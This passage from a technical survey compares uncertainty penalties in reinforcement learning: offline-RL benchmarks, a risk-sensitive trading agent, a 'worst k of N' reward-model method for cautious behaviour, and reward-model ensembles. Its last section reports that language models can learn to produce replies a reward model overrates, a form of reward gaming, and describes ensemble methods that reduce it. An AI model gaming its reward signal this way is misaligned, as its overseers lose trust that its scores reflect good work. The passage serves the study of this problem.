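
| Penalty | One network per model | Lower of two networks per model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8 | 70.7 |
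| Random variation predicted by the models (MOPO) | 52.1 | 66.8 |
| Ensemble standard deviation | 55.8 | 72.7 |
| Standard deviation including later steps (√U) | 70.4 | 70.2 |

Each form of pessimism, the full penalty or taking the lower of two estimates, raised the average by more than 20 points. Using both brought no further gain. Adding the second network to the agent with the full penalty raised its score on six datasets and lowered it on the other six.

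The results differ widely between datasets, which the averages don't show. On a dataset of mixed early experience from Hopper, a one-legged robot, the agent without any pessimism scored 38. The full penalty raised this to 102, and the minimum alone to 100, but the two together reached only 86, with large differences between runs. When Hopper's data came from random movement, the minimum alone left the score at about 10, while the full penalty raised it to 28 and the combination to 32. On random data from HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, the agent scored about 34 without pessimism, and neither form of pessimism improved much on that.

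Luis and colleagues suspect that the combination was too pessimistic and that a λ closer to 0 would have worked better. This is plausible because the minimum already lowers uncertain values and their estimate of U is large. But they kept λ at −1 in all these runs, so they did not test this explanation directly.

MOPO, an earlier method by Yu and colleagues, penalises the random variation that the models predict in the next state, which is closer to outcome variance than to model uncertainty. With one network per model, it improved the average by only 3 points. This fits the idea that errors about unfamiliar actions, not chance, are the main danger in fixed data. The comparison needs care, though, because programming details mattered more than most of the differences between penalties in the right-hand column of the table. MOPO averaged only 49.4 in results from an older program, against 66.8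 in the researchers' own version with two networks.

The scores are now mainly of historical interest. Even at the time, a competing method called CBOP, which also penalises uncertainty, averaged 79.3.

### Two penalties in a trading agent

*Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Agents for Trading Markets* (Gao, Lui and Hernandez-Leal, 2021) describes a stock-trading agent that guards against both outcome variance and sampling error. It uses several Q-tables instead of neural networks, but the ensemble works the same way. Each new experience has only about a 37% chance of updating any given table, so the tables learn from different samples.

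The agent uses exponential utility to guard against variance in outcomes, with the same update as Su and colleagues' algorithm. To deal with sampling error, it picks one table at random and subtracts λ times the variance across all the tables from each Q-value in that table. If three tables value an order at 4, 5 and 9, the variance is 7. With λ at 0.5, the agent subtracts 3.5 and scores the order at 0.5, 1.5 or 5.5, depending on which table it picked.

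Gao and colleagues prove that all the tables converge to the same values, so the variance between them disappears but the effect of the exponential utility remains. After training, the algorithm returns the plain average of the tables, without the variance penalty, so the penalty affects only which orders the agent tries while learning. It steers the agent away from uncertain orders, whereas Luis and colleagues' exploring agent seeks uncertainty out. In a market, where a bad trial costs real money, this caution may be worth the slower learning.

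The researchers tested their agents in a market simulator that replays real trading data for one stock. Every second, an agent could buy or sell at one of six limit prices or do nothing, and its reward was the change in its portfolio's value. They report Sharpe ratios, the average profit divided by its standard deviation, from 80 simulations.

| Agent | Against its own kind | Against utility only | Against variance penalty | Against averaged updates |
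|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility only | 0.91 | – | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Utility and variance penalty | 1.03 | 0.80 | – | 0.78 |
| Utility and averaged updates | 2.22 | 1.08 | 1.44 | – |

The variance penalty improved the ratio by 9% to 14% compared with utility alone. The best agent uses averaging to make its updates less noisy. According to the paper's text, this agent also penalises variance when choosing actions, but the printed algorithm contains no such penalty. If the program followed the printed version, less noisy learning helped much more than avoiding uncertain orders. The researchers did not vary λ or report how much the ratios varied between simulations.

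In another version, the agent trains against an adversary that tries to lower its profit and increase its variance. *Risk Averse Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* had introduced this setup for driving. Gao and colleagues then tested this version and the one with only the variance penalty in disturbed markets. With the trained adversary in the market, the ratio was 0.93 for the agent that had trained against it and 0.53 for the other. With traders who place random orders, the ratios were 1.07 and 0.95.

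The test with random traders, where the gain was only 12%, is better evidence of general robustness, because the larger gain came against the same adversary the agent had met in training. The update as printed values the next state by the highest Q-value over both players' actions, which in effect assumes that the adversary will help the agent. Littman's minimax-Q instead assumes the most damaging reply. Since the printed update does not account for the adversary's worst-case move, any robustness in the trading agent must come from training in a disturbed market.

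### The worst k of N reward models

The trading agents learned in the kind of market where they would later operate, but Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Be Cautious*, study what an agent does in a situation its training never covered, with no rewards to learn from. They train many networks to predict rewards. The agent then improves its policy in rounds. In each round, it draws N of these networks, finds the k under which its current policy does worst, and adjusts the policy to do better on the average of those k.

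If k equals N, the agent maximises the average prediction. If k is 1 and N is large, it prepares for something close to the worst prediction. How cautious the agent is depends on N as well as on the ratio of k to N. For normally distributed predictions, the lowest of ten lies on average 1.54 standard deviations below the mean, while the two lowest of 20 lie on average 1.64 below it. As N grows with the ratio fixed at one tenth, this distance approaches 1.75.

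Their main test uses handwritten digits. The agent sees an image and chooses among 11 actions. Ten of them each name a digit and give a reward of 1 if correct and 0 otherwise. The eleventh always gives 0.25, and the researchers describe it as asking for help. The agent trains on 60,000 digits and then sees pictures of clothing or letters. It is never told that the eleventh action is safe. The rewards do not depend on chance, so a penalty on outcome variance would have no effect.

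Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2021) explain in an earlier version of the paper why the agent can still discover the safe action. Training tends to favour networks with small weights. Because the help action always gives the same reward, each network can predict that reward with a constant, without using the image. All the networks therefore predict about 0.25 for help even when shown a picture of a shoe, while their predictions for the digits differ.

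With k at 1, a larger N makes the agent more cautious. Suppose some of the networks predict a reward of 1 for calling a shoe an 8, the rest predict 0, and all of them predict 0 for every other digit. The agent gets 1 only if all N networks drawn predict 1 for the 8. If 90% of the networks do, this happens in 35% of draws of 10 but only 12% of draws of 20. The agent would therefore call the shoe an 8 with N at 10 and ask for help with N at 20.

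| Setting | Average of the k lowest, in standard deviations below the mean | Share of networks that must favour the 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 0 | 25% |
| 5 of 10 | 0.74 | 60% |
| 1 of 10 | 1.54 | 87% |
| 1 of 20 | 1.87 | 93% |

The experiments, which used 2,000 networks, showed the same order. When planning for one image at a time under the most cautious setting, 1 of 20, the agent asked for help with 89% of the clothing images and 68% of the letters. With policies based on a single reward network, it asked for help with about 2% and 1%, respectively. Caution had little effect on performance with familiar digits. The cautious agent asked for help with fewer than 2% of them, and the agent classified at least 96.9% correctly under every setting.

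With the same setting, the agent was much less cautious when it planned for all the images together, asking for help with only 29% of the clothing images and about 6% of the letters. It then looks for the network that does worst on average over thousands of images, and a network that is pessimistic about one shoe may be optimistic about the next. When the agent plans for one image at a time, it can pick a different worst network for each. Robust MDPs that treat every state independently are more pessimistic for the same reason. Whether the agent planned for one image or for all of them changed its behaviour at least as much as k and N did.

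The cautious agents asked for help with nearly all the unfamiliar images when the reward for help was 0.5, and less often when it was 0.1. At 0.5, the 1-of-20 agent also asked for help with up to 7.6% of familiar digits.

In a harder task, no action was safe for every image. Answering with digit d earned d + 1 if correct and lost (d + 2)/9 if wrong. Calling an image a 9 could win 10 or lose 1.22, while calling it a 0 could win 1 or lose 0.22. For a random digit, every answer has an expected reward of −0.1. On images of clothing, the cautious agents chose lower digits on average, which limited their possible losses. When the researchers added a help action that was only sometimes available, the cautious agents used it often when it was available and never when it was not.

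The agent also needed enough data to learn caution. The researchers repeated the first task with slightly noisy rewards and trained the networks on 600, 6,000 or 60,000 digits. With 600, a lower k did not make the agent ask for help more often, because the networks had not yet learned that asking for help always gives about the same reward. With 6,000, the effect of k was stronger than with the full dataset. As in the archery test, a strong penalty was unreliable when data were scarce, although here the agent failed to recognise the safe action, rather than falling back on a bad one.

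The last test used a simulated car on a two-lane road. The car earned 1 for each square it moved forward, lost 2 for each square off the road, and lost twice its speed for hitting an obstacle. During training, obstacles appeared only beside the road. When they later appeared on the road, agents with k equal to N almost always drove at full speed. More cautious agents drove more slowly, hit fewer obstacles, and hit them at lower speeds.

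The cautious agents slowed down because some networks predicted that a collision on the road would be as bad as one beside it. If 5% of the networks make this prediction, a random sample of 20 will include at least one of them 64% of the time. If none does, no choice of k and N will make the car avoid the obstacle, so the method depends on at least a few networks generalising correctly.

Mohammedalamen and colleagues tested caution only about unknown rewards; the transition probabilities were known. They also stored the policy as a table, which limits the size of the problems it can handle. Each image experiment took about 50 hours on a graphics processor, mostly because of the 2,000 networks.

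### Reward models for language models

Developers often train language models with a reward model, a network that predicts which replies people will prefer. The language model may then learn to produce replies that the reward model overrates. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways of combining scores from several reward models: the mean, the mean minus a multiple of the variance, and the minimum. If three models score one reply at 2, 2 and 8 and another at 3, 3 and 3, the mean ranks the first reply higher and the minimum ranks the second higher. A variance penalty with a weight of 0.1 also ranks the second higher, because it lowers the first reply's score to 2.8. The study used a much larger reward model in place of human judgement. The variance penalty and the minimum both almost eliminated overoptimization when the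 system picked the best of many sampled replies, and reduced it when the language model itself learned from the scores. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) found that ensembles reduce the problem but do not remove it, because all the reward models can overrate the same kind of reply.
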